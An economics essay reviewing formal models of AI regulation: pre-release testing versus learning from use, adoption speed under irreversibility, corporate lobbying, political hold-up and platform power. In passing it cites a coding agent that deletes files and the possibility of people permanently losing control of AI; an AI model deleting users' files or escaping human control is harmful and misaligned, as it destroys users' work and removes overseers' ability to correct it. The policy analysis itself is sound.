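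Tests can show whether a model can break into a computer network, but they can't replace learning by doing. OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, passed all its clinical trials and, as Callander and Li note, still works for the narrow medical purpose it was designed for. But it also played a central part in the American opioid epidemic, a risk that no trial was large enough to reveal.

Companies may also manipulate the evidence. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI testing with financial regulators' stress tests, which firms tend to game, and suggests that AI companies might have considerable leeway to do the same. Auditors who see only what a company has prepared still have to trust the company in part.

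In other fields, regulators can demand confidential information. Drug regulators can inspect factories, tax authorities can demand financial records, and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial documents. *An Economy of AI Agents* argues that these powers exist because governments had already decided what firms must do, whereas they don't yet know whether or how to regulate AI. This makes it harder to say what information governments are entitled to, but they can still ask for it. For example, a government could reasonably want to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon, even if it hasn't decided what to do about the answer.

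### Who should look for harms?

All of this assumes that somebody already has the information. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask who should produce it. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether the product is harmful. Putting more resources into investigation makes the firm more likely to learn the truth but less likely to have a product. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if it has proof of harm, and can sometimes ban a product without proof.

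Ideally, whoever can investigate more cheaply should do most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues would give that role to regulators in aerospace, where innovation needs scarce talent and methods for assessing harm are well established, and to firms in digital platforms, where regulators find harms costly to assess.

A regulator who makes efficient decisions gives the firm no reason to investigate whether its product is harmful. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so the firm gains nothing by investigating and may discover harm it would be fined for. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product, so the firm might investigate in order to avoid the ban and keep its profit. But the regulator investigates hard enough only if it can collect very large fines, and those fines take all of that profit.

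A government can get the firm to investigate its product's harm by making the regulator behave worse, for example by limiting fines and investigations while allowing bans without proof. Doing so is often not worthwhile. In one numerical example, a product is worth 2 to society before counting harm. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. If the expected harm is 1.65, worsening the regulator's behavior becomes worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%.

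Competition makes each firm investigate less, because a firm that diverts resources to looking for harm is more likely to lose the market. In another example, a firm without competitors spends 47.5% of its resources on looking for harm. If two firms compete and luck plays little part in who wins, neither spends anything. If luck matters a lot, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 52%, slightly better than with a single firm. The frontier labs may be closer to the low-luck case, because their progress depends so much on computing power. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, but Figueroa and colleagues note that the company never delivered that share and disbanded the team.

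They focus on products that are hard to change once someone discovers the harm, such as asbestos or tobacco. AI labs can often retrain a model or add safeguards, so investigating harms can also show them what to fix. Labs therefore have a good reason to look for faults that annoy paying customers, such as a coding agent that deletes files, but less reason to look for harms to everyone else.

Figueroa and colleagues also assume that whatever the firm discovers becomes public, and leave concealment to future work. Callander and Li assume that firms already know everything and choose what to reveal. Real labs can avoid investigating a question, or investigate it and keep the answer to themselves, and an outsider may be unable to tell which they did.

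### What companies put in writing

US federal agencies often invite the public to comment on proposed rules or answer requests for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence people offered in these comments on AI. They collected 40 dockets, the public files for such proposals and requests, from ten agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and files without usable text, they used AI models to extract citations from the remaining 2,664 comments.

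Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match, which is one worry about regulatory capture. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society organisations 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times, while individuals cited about 40% fewer than businesses. The largest difference was in research articles, which universities cited roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

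Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, either. About 56% of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed at the time, compared with 38.5% for universities, though Tran and colleagues present that comparison as a lead for further study.

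The study can't show whether any of this influenced officials, because many of the dockets haven't yet led to a regulation. It also covers only what companies wrote in public, and companies have other ways to lobby. But the results are relevant to Callander and Li's assumption that lobbying is cheap talk. An official can look up a court case or a journal article that a university cites, but a company's unsupported statement about its own product is much harder to check. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses rely more on their status and experience than on outside evidence. Counting citations can't show whether a company left out something it knew. To find that out, an official would need access to the company's own test results.

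## Should regulators slow a technology until its harms are known?

Slowing a technology makes sense only if society can use the extra time to learn or prepare. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives as time passes, and conclude that society should adopt AI gradually, perhaps over decades. Gans assumes that evidence comes from use, so a regulator who delays may learn nothing by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) points out that learning by doing can spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting postpones any benefits.

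### If evidence arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the new technology can switch back, but others cannot. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

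The planner starts with a probability μ that there will be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a constant rate of λ a year, so every quiet year is mildly good news:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, which means that a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The planner's estimate then falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year and reaches 8.4% after 20 years. The equation doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology. If a disaster arrives while nobody is using it, the planner learns of the danger and no harm is done.

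A sector should switch once this year's gain outweighs the expected cost of getting stuck. Let r be the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, and D the damage a disaster would do in the sector each year, as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt when

1 − r > μλη × [r/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − 1)/(ρ − gₙ)]

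The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket holds the long-run cost of being stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the damage beyond what the new technology produces. The planner discounts future years at the rate ρ, and the old and new technologies grow at the rates gₒ and gₙ. Solving for D gives the adoption threshold:

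L = 1 + (ρ − gₙ) × [(1 − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − gₒ)]

Sectors where the new technology would do less damage than a threshold, L, adopt it, and the rest wait. As the planner becomes less worried and the technology's advantage over the old one grows, L rises and sectors with higher potential damage adopt it too.

For their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4% and let the old technology grow at 2% a year. The two technologies start out equally good, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the adopting sectors can't switch back. The 20% starting probability is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser disasters. The threshold then gives these adoption paths:

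| Year | Probability of a disaster, if none so far | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is complete in year 43 if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and in year 59 if it grows by 3.8%. The published article and Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper both give these times as about 40 years and almost 60.

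These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. If a disaster took two years on average to show itself instead of 20, and everything else stayed the same, adoption would be complete after about 11½ years at the lower growth rate and 13 at the higher. The growth rates come from a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. The top of that range would mean growth of 5.6%, which this version of the model can't handle because the value of the future becomes infinite when the new technology grows faster than the discount rate.

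### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster, though this seems odd. Consider a sector in year 30 where a disaster would do damage worth twice the sector's output. If the new technology has improved by 2.6% a year, it is about 20% better than the old one, and the sector should adopt it. If it has improved by 3.8% a year, it is about 72% better, and the sector should wait.

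The reason is that a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the damage is permanent in a sector that can't stop using it. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology is worth 71 today if growth is 2.6%, and 500 if growth is 3.8%. The gain from switching a year earlier rises with growth too, but by much less. Delay also sacrifices relatively little of the total benefit when growth is fast, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

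The result that faster growth slows adoption requires damage to grow with the technology's capabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) holds the damage constant instead and finds that faster growth then speeds up adoption. It finds the same effect in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

Some argue that many of the harms people fear from AI grow with its abilities. That is convincing for hacking, where a more capable model can break into more systems. It is less obviously true of homework, because a chatbot that writes a passable essay already lets a pupil avoid learning to write one, and one that writes a brilliant essay may not do much more harm.

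Companies would not follow the planner's timetable, because other people suffer part of the damage. In a second illustration, a firm that would cause damage of 4 bears only 2 of it. Without regulation, firms would complete adoption by about year 30 at the lower growth rate and year 40 at the higher, more than a decade too early in both cases. On these assumptions, the case for regulation therefore depends on who bears the harm as well as on how large it might be.

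### If evidence comes from use

Gans uses a simpler model with two periods. In each, a regulator chooses how widely society uses AI, from not at all (0) to everywhere (1). Full use brings a benefit b in each period. The AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full use also does damage d. Because d exceeds b, a regulator who knew the AI was harmful would not allow it.

If the AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out after the first period equals the level of use in that period, x. At x = 0.3 that chance is 30%, and at x = 0 the regulator learns nothing.

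Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the probability of harm is 20%, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so a benefit in the second period counts for 90% of the same benefit in the first. Expected damage from full use is 0.8, so the regulator expects a net gain of 0.2 per period even without learning anything. The regulator must decide how much AI to allow at the start.

Suppose first that the regulator can withdraw the AI. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 0.2 and reveals whether the AI is harmful. If it is safe, which has an 80% chance, society keeps using it and gains 1. If it is harmful, the regulator withdraws it and society gets 0. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the total is 0.92. A regulator who allowed no use in the first period would have learned nothing by the second, and would expect only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

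For any level of first-period use, the total is

V = x(b − μd) + δ[(b − μd) + xμ(d − b)]

The last term is the value of learning. With probability xμ, the harm comes to light and society avoids the net loss d − b in the second period. In the example, V = 0.18 + 0.74x, so V rises with use and full adoption is best.

It can even be right to adopt an AI that will probably do more harm than good in the first period. Without learning, the regulator should refuse once the probability of harm passes b/d, or 25%. With learning, full adoption pays as long as b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, so the limit becomes

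μ = (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

or about 39% in the example. Gans's draft of January 2024 has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 61%. That can't be right, because at a 50% probability of harm the regulator would expect to lose 0.55.

### If nobody can undo it

Now suppose that whatever society adopts in the first period stays in use in the second. Learning about a harm no longer rescues the people already exposed to it. It only stops the AI from spreading to everyone else, so the value becomes

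V = x(b − μd) + δ[(b − μd) + μ(d − b)x(1 − x)]

The product x(1 − x) shows the problem. More use makes it likelier that the harm comes to light, but leaves fewer people to protect when it does. On its own, that product would be largest at one half. The expected net gain in the first period pushes the best level somewhat higher:

x = ½ + (b − μd)/[2δμ(d − b)]

In the example this is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 0.69. Here too the formula printed in the draft gives a different answer, 0.94, which doesn't maximise the value the draft sets out.

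| Use in the first period | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 69% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Full | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Irreversibility makes this regulator more cautious, but not enough to wait. For a more worried regulator, who puts the probability of harm at 26%, AI wouldn't be worth adopting if nothing could be learned from its use. Because the regulator can learn, the best policy is to allow about 47% use and see what happens. Above a probability of about 29%, experimenting isn't worthwhile.

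Most real technologies fall between these cases. If the regulator in the same example could withdraw some uses but not others, full adoption would remain best until the share it couldn't withdraw passed about 69%. If half the uses were permanent, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, Gans's regulator would still allow all of them at once.

So the difference between the two papers' advice depends more on their assumptions about learning than on irreversibility. Suppose we apply Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption to Gans's example: adoption is still irreversible, but laboratory tests have some chance of finding the harm during the first period whether or not anyone uses the AI. Adopting early then teaches the regulator nothing extra and exposes people to a harm that the tests might have caught. The regulator should allow no use until the second period if the tests have more than a 37% chance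 of finding the harm, and full adoption is best if the chance is lower.

### How much use does it take?

In Gans's model, learning depends closely on scale, and a 69% chance of finding the harm requires 69% use. Guerreiro and colleagues' model lets regulators learn more from a small release. Some number of users is enough to reveal the harm for certain, and the chance that a smaller group reveals it is the group's share of that number, raised to a power below 1. Suppose that number is a million and the regulator tries the AI on 10,000 users. The trial has a 10% chance of revealing the harm if the power is 0.5, and a 63% chance if the power is 0.1.

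A sufficiently informative small trial would change Gans's answer. In the irreversible example, a trial covering 5% of uses with a 60% chance of revealing the harm would be worth 0.50, compared with 0.43 from letting the AI spread to 69%. Gans seems to broadly agree, since *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. The argument for learning by doing therefore supports only as much use as it takes to learn, which may be far less than companies would like to sell.

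Companies face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot project as a middle course between deploying AI and waiting. The firm pays a limited cost to learn how AI works in its own organisation, and can still abandon it. Waiting also keeps the firm's options open, but the firm doesn't gain that knowledge. However, a firm mainly has to consider its own costs and profits, while a regulator also has to consider people who never agreed to take part.

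Guerreiro and colleagues see the restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of a limited trial. The example is imperfect, because watching security teams use a model reveals little about how it would affect pupils or people who use it for companionship.

### Which harms need which kind of evidence?

Laboratory evidence is most useful where the thing being tested behaves much the same outside the laboratory. Gans cites drugs and building codes as areas where governments already screen products before release. Dangerous AI capabilities often carry over from the laboratory too. A model that can break into a realistic copy of a company's network can probably break into the real one, and testers can discover this before the model is sold.

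In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that AI poses real risks, including in cybersecurity and biology, but believed that the only way to deal with them properly was to "ship product and learn". A company surely learns things from shipping that its tests missed. But tests can reveal a good deal about hacking and biology risks before release, and a company that sells AI has other reasons to prefer shipping.

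Even for these harms, waiting alone isn't enough. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equation, evidence arrives over time, but in reality someone has to get access to the AI model and test it. According to Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. Governments would learn very little from a six-month pause if nobody outside the labs could examine the models.

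Some harms are too large to risk learning about from experience. Gans's formula partly accounts for this. If damage were 100 instead of 4, a regulator should refuse to try the AI once the probability of harm passed about 2%, even if the regulator could withdraw it afterwards. But the model assumes there is a second period in which to withdraw the AI, and there might not be one if people permanently lost control of AI.

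For that danger, the main reason to delay may be to gain time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026; Li Gan, not Joshua Gans) models a lab that divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make AI more capable and research to make it safer. Extra time helps only if safety research done in that time reduces the danger, and nobody has measured how much it would.

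In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that puts safety research first cuts this to 8% but loses 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is just productive enough for the rule to meet its guarantees on both risk and delay. If the research were less productive, the rule would miss at least one of them. The regulator has to choose the rule before knowing how productive the research will be, which is much the same difficulty that Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans started with.

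Jobs are different again, because a labour market can't be reproduced in a laboratory. A trial in one office can show whether AI does the work of an accounts clerk, but not what happens to wages when every office tries it in the same year, or whether the clerks find other work. Gans's assumption looks right here, and governments will learn most of what they need to know from real use.

Fast adoption can still do harm. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), workers who lose routine jobs have to retrain, but retraining places are limited. When firms adopt AI faster, more workers queue for those places at once, and some leave work for good. Firms ignore the crowding they cause, so they adopt AI faster than would be best for society. The best speed rises if the government adds places. This reason to go slower doesn't depend on learning, so it would apply even if the government already knew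 exactly which jobs AI would replace.

Dependence on chatbots probably takes both use and time to detect. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, some side effects come to light only after a technology has been used on a certain scale for long enough. Regulators couldn't learn what ten years with an AI tutor does to a child by letting every school adopt one for a year, or by keeping tutors out of every school for ten years. They would learn the most by letting some schools use tutors for years while comparable schools went without. The trial would need many schools, but far from all of them.

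It would also be hard to sustain, because parents at the other schools would complain if the tutors seemed to work, and companies would want the larger market long before the results were in. Each government also has an incentive to let others run the experiment. Gans points out that countries can learn from one another's adoption of AI, which benefits all of them but usually means too few volunteer to go first.

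### What makes adoption reversible?

Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The software would be easy to switch off, so the difficulty must lie in how people have adapted to it, such as teachers rebuilding their courses or pupils not learning to manage without help.

Skills are probably the most worrying case. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who become experts by practising. AI makes them more productive immediately but may slow the growth of their skills. In Cai's calibrated economy, workers end up split between a highly skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends completely on AI. Taking AI away from the low-skilled group would do far more harm than never having given it to them. If Cai is right, adoption becomes harder to reverse the longer it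 lasts, even if the technology doesn't change and no company lobbies.

A regulator who wanted to learn by doing would have reason to be more careful with open-weight releases than with equally capable models that a lab runs on its own servers. The lab can withdraw a chatbot it hosts from every customer on the same day, but it can't take back an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

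If a technology proves harmful, regulators also need a workable alternative to switch to. Gans worries that research is converging on a few ways of building AI, and that by the time a harm appears, the alternatives may have fallen too far behind to replace them. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria drove early choices of reactor design that might have been different if safety and efficiency had come first. He proposes that governments fund research into less popular approaches, even while another approach dominates the market.

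Reducing the damage a technology does can partly make up for being unable to withdraw it. Gans suggests investing in areas such as cybersecurity, social security and tools against misinformation. If that cut the damage in his example from 4 to 2, full adoption would be best even if nobody could undo it. Learning about the harms would also be less urgent, because finding out early would prevent less damage.

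However, withdrawing a product only prevents further harm. Pupils who spent five years with a bad AI tutor don't get those years back when the school removes it. In Gans's reversible case, the damage done in the first period still counts, and full adoption is the better choice only because the chance of harm is fairly low and the benefits are large. If harm were more likely or the benefits smaller, full adoption could be a mistake even though the technology is reversible.

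### A regulator who always gets the last word

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, take the technology's reversibility as given. In their model, the chance that a sector gets stuck is the same after one year as after 40. Wide use doesn't make the technology harder to withdraw in either model, though Cai's model of skills suggests that it would.

In Gans's model, the regulator also never loses the authority to act. When the technology turns out to be harmful, every sector that can return to the old one does so, and the regulator sets use to zero without having to win a vote. Gans acknowledges that his paper leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, and he doubts that laboratory tests or market experience could teach governments much about it.

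The omission matters because much of the case for fast adoption depends on being able to reverse it. In the reversible example, full adoption is worth 0.92, of which 0.54 comes from being able to withdraw the AI if it proves harmful. If the industry could block the withdrawal, full adoption would be worth only 0.38, and the regulator would have done better to stop at 69% adoption, even though the technology itself was easy to switch off.

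## How does success in the market become political power?

Outside Gans's model, a regulator needs politicians' support to withdraw a harmful technology, so an industry can block the withdrawal by giving them enough reason to take its side. Callander lists four things that help an interest group deliver votes: the number of voters who work in the industry or its supply chain, a message that the public finds sympathetic, money, and coverage, which depends on where the group's voters live and on the electoral system. For example, 50,000 workers can threaten 25 politicians if 2,000 of them live in each of 25 closely fought constituencies, but they have little influence if they all live in one safe constituency, where the politician would win anyway.

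Market success brings a company money directly, but it doesn't necessarily bring other sources of political power, such as widespread jobs and public sympathy. A frontier lab can be worth more than a carmaker while employing far fewer people, most of them in a few cities. If it earns its money by replacing office workers, each sale may also reduce public sympathy for it. The carmaker has factories and dealers in many constituencies, so legislators may listen to it more, even in a year when it makes a loss.

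Callander cites the crypto industry as a warning about money in politics. The industry used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. This shows how fast an industry can turn market value into campaign money, but not how much that money influenced policy. AI companies and their investors have since begun to spend heavily on elections too.

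Callander's list of four sources may be incomplete. Khomyanin and Prufer (2025) argue that a company also gains political power when a government comes to depend on its investment, especially in digital markets, where the company can withdraw a service at short notice. OpenAI is among their examples. Callander also doesn't say how much each source counts, so it is easier to explain a result with the list afterwards than to predict one. Formal models describe more precisely how market power turns into political power.

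### A feedback loop with a limit

Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, model two firms that compete year after year. One of them, the leader, has better technology. A self-interested politician can impose a minimum technical standard that only the leader meets, which shuts the other firm out of the market. In return, the leader gives the politician a share of what it gains, for example as campaign support:

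payment = ρ × [M(l) − C(l, f)]

Here l and f are the technology levels of the leader and the follower. M is the leader's profit as a monopoly, C is its profit when it has to compete, and ρ is the politician's share of the difference.

Market power and political power reinforce each other. A firm that gets ahead, at first by luck, can buy political protection that keeps a rival out of the market. The rival can't improve while it is excluded, so the leader can invest and pull further ahead.

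The loop has a limit because a very strong leader hardly needs protection. The following figures, in billions of dollars a year, are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions:

| Leader's technology | Profit as a monopoly | Profit with a competitor | Value of protection | Politician's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Better | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Best | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0.2 |

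When the leader has the best technology, the politician can earn more by letting the follower compete again for a while. Suppose that a year of competition would let the follower catch up enough to cut the leader's competitive profit from $12 billion to $11.5 billion. Protection would then be worth $2.5 billion to the leader, and the politician would collect $250 million a year instead of $200 million. If the politician values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, the extra $50 million a year is worth $450 million today, more than the $200 million the politician gives up during the year without protection.

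If the leader merely has better technology, a year of competition might cut its competitive profit only from $10 billion to $9.8 billion. The politician would give up $300 million to gain $180 million by ending this protection, so the politician keeps protecting the leader.

Foarta and colleagues call this "managed competition", and the leading firm anticipates it. With protection and the better technology, the firm keeps $12.7 billion after paying the politician. If it upgraded to the best technology, it would lose its protection and earn $12 billion, less the cost of the upgrade, so it stops investing. A monopoly with guaranteed protection would have upgraded if the cost was below $1.1 billion, and a firm facing normal competition would have upgraded at a cost of up to $2 billion. The public ends up with a monopoly and mediocre technology. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business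 (2023), Sugaya compares this to developing countries that shield local businesses from international competition and lag far behind the most productive economies.

The result changes if the excluded firm would eventually leave the market for good. The politician then has to let that firm compete from time to time to keep it from leaving, and the leader keeps investing during those periods. The leader ends up as an unprotected monopoly with advanced technology. An outsider would probably think it had won on merit, although its first lead came from luck and politics helped preserve it.

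In Callander's later chapter, an industry's political power grows as the industry does. The earlier model gives some reason to doubt this, because its politicians turn against a company that becomes too dominant. But they do so to protect their own income, and never try to prevent harm to the public. The model also deals only with protection from competitors, and a company that no longer needs such protection may still be strong enough to defeat a safety law.

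### Escaping regulation without lobbying

Gratton and Lee (2026), in *Market Power Is Power*, show how a company can escape regulation without spending anything on politics, through its choice of what to build. They call this political hold-up. The company makes an investment that it can't undo, and voters who would have supported a regulation beforehand then find that the regulation would take away a product they want or make it much more expensive.

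Everyone in the model is both a consumer and a voter. A company can make a new product with one of several technologies. Production harms everybody a little, including people who don't buy the product, unless the law forbids the harmful method. Voters can pass such a law before the company chooses its technology, and they can pass or repeal one afterwards, each time by simple majority. The company can't change its technology once it has chosen. Nobody lobbies, and everybody knows what each technology would cost with and without the law.

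Suppose the product is an AI assistant that records the people around its user, and the lost privacy costs every person $10 a month. The company can build an assistant that would work almost as well without the recordings, or one that depends on them.

| Design | Monthly price if recording is legal | Monthly price under a ban | Voters against a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | $33 | $34 | 0% |
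| Dependent | $32 | $64 | 51% |

Before the company builds anything, every voter would prefer the adaptable assistant with a ban to the dependent assistant without one, because the adaptable assistant costs $2 more and the ban saves everyone $10 of harm.

Once the company has built the dependent assistant, a ban would double its price. Anyone who values the assistant at more than $42, its $32 price plus the harm, would lose from a ban. Suppose 88% of people would buy it at $32 and 51% would still buy it at $42. A majority now opposes the ban and will repeal one that voters passed earlier. The company therefore builds the dependent assistant, because if half of each price is profit, it makes about $14.10 a month per member of the population, compared with about $13.20 from the adaptable one under a ban.

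This works only for a company with market power. It must be able to pass the cost of complying on to its customers, because if competition kept its prices down, a ban would hurt only the company and voters would support the ban. It also needs enough customers to make up a majority, and a large enough mark-up to afford a design it might not otherwise have chosen. If customers are equally sensitive to price at every price level, these conditions depend only on the company's market share and its Lerner index, the share of the price that exceeds the cost of production. In the example the index is 50%.

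The company may even build something that is worse for everyone. Suppose a third design would sell for $31 with recordings and $35 without them. A ban would add only $4 to its price, which is less than the harm, so voters would ban the recordings. To avoid the ban, the company builds the dependent assistant instead, and people pay $32 and still lose their privacy. If voters had no power to regulate, the company would build the third design, and people would lose the same privacy but pay $31.

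### Why bans, taxes and experts don't solve it

Passing a ban before the company builds anything doesn't help, because the same voters can repeal it later. Handing the decision to an expert agency also fails, because a majority that wants to keep the product can take away the agency's powers, even if the agency would hold firm. Voters could also promise to let the company regulate itself, so that it at least has no reason to pick a wasteful design, but they would want to break that promise once the company had built something they could easily regulate.

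The same 51% would also vote against a tax. If the company had to pay $10 a month for every person it harmed and the government shared out the money, the public would be fully compensated, but only if the company kept selling the dependent assistant. The tax would cut its profit on that assistant from about $14.10 to $4.10 per person, and it could make about $7 by giving up the recordings and charging $64. Voters can work this out, so they know the tax would bring them a $64 assistant and no revenue. Gratton and Lee find that taxes do weaken the company's position, because it needs a technology that makes its threat to switch believable.

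In the race Callander describes, policymakers can still win if they learn what to do in time. Gratton and Lee's voters lose even though they know everything from the start, because they can't commit to a decision they will later regret.

Gratton and Lee suggest that companies will find it easier to avoid regulation with newer technologies such as AI, because the public knows less about them. Voters who can't tell whether a company could comply cheaply may leave its product unregulated for fear of losing it. But disclosure can backfire, because a company may switch to a design that makes compliance expensive if voters learn that it could comply cheaply.

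The theory relies on demanding assumptions and has no data to support it. Real voters seldom decide on one regulation at a time, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws even after public opinion changes. A company would also rarely have half the electorate as customers, though Gratton and Lee point out that the people most affected by a product are the most likely to vote on its regulation, so a smaller share may be enough. For AI, much depends on what a lab can't undo. A business built on advertising or collecting personal data would be much harder to change than a model, and so more useful for political hold-up.

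A company doing this is also hard to spot. Gratton and Lee mention Apple, which warned that letting other companies' app stores onto the iPhone would make the phone less secure, but they can't say whether the warning is true. A company might build a closed system because it is safer, and then find that it is also a good defence against regulation.

### Users as political allies

Gratton and Lee quote Mark MacGann, former head of public policy at the ride-hailing company Uber: "We weaponized our customers." Political scientists had already studied this tactic. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) use the term platform power for the influence of companies through which many people get goods, services or information. Politicians leave these companies alone because they fear angering the users who rely on them. Platform power differs from lobbying and from the older threat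 to move investment elsewhere. Unlike political hold-up, it doesn't require a company to design its product with regulation in mind.

A company needs more than its customers' dependence to gain political power. People depend on their electricity company, but they don't love it, and they want the state to keep its prices down. Culpepper and Thelen argue that users of Amazon or Google feel differently because these companies seem to have freed them from high prices and inconvenience.

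Users must also be able to vote for the politicians concerned, which Callander calls coverage. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city where they ride, whereas Airbnb's guests are visitors who vote somewhere else. Mayors in several countries have regulated Airbnb more than Uber, and Airbnb took its lobbying to the European Union, where many more of its customers are constituents.

Platform power weakens when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, Uber's opponents made tax the main issue. The country's largest union paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman", who praises the new service until colleagues and his mother-in-law show him how it undermines the welfare state. The videos were viewed more than 2.4 million times in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the argument. Platform power is also weaker against officials who don't face election. Facebook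 spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service in India and urged users to write to the telecommunications regulator, but the regulator ruled against the company in 2016.

New York's dealings with Uber show both the strength and the limits of platform power. In 2015 the mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the growth of Uber and similar services. Uber added a "de Blasio" tab to its app that showed passengers how long they might wait for a car under the proposal and let them send the city a protest. As Culpepper and Thelen explain, a button like this removes the effort that normally stops a large group of consumers from organising, and lets the company decide what their message says. The city dropped the plan and agreed to study traffic instead. But in 2018 the city council passed a one-year freeze on new licences for most such cars.

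Uber was larger in 2018 than in 2015, yet the second attempt was no harder, so political power does not simply grow with a company's market. By 2018 the harms were easier to see. The streets were more crowded, drivers were earning less, and several drivers' suicides had turned a dispute about waiting times into one about how people should be able to make a living. Drivers had also organised in favour of a cap. The freeze left existing cars on the road, so in Gratton and Lee's terms, little of its cost fell on passengers, who would have lost more from a measure that took cars away.

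One city's experience isn't enough to tell which of these changes mattered most, but it suggests that growth can create opponents as well as allies. Still, the council only stopped further growth and didn't bring the number of cars back down to its 2015 level.

Chatbots are more like Uber than Airbnb in this respect, because their users can vote where they use the service. A proposal to make a popular chatbot slower or more expensive would probably meet similar resistance, but one about what it says to children might not, because many users are also parents.

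### Do mergers lead to more lobbying?

The best statistical evidence comes from company mergers, which are useful to study because they suddenly change the level of competition. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tracks companies registered with the US financial regulator from 1999 to 2017 and compares their political spending before and after they merged. The pre-merger figure is the total spending of the companies that later merged, so an increase couldn't come just from combining two budgets.

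In one model, lobbying is expected to rise when competing firms merge, because competition reduces what an industry gains from a favourable rule. In the simplest version of the model, a rule that raises demand is worth an eighth more to one merged firm than to two competing firms combined.

| Outcome | Change after an average merger | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | Up $70,000 to $180,000 | 15% to 35% of what merging firms spent on average |
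| Campaign contributions per half-year | Up $4,000 to $10,000 | Not statistically significant in every analysis |
| Setting up an in-house lobbying team for the first time | Up 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points | 8% of firms lobbied at the start |
| Setting up a committee for campaign contributions | Up 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points | 5% of firms had one at the start |

The rise in lobbying after a merger tends to last. Once the average company had set up its own lobbying team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. Both the merged companies and trade associations lobbied more after mergers.

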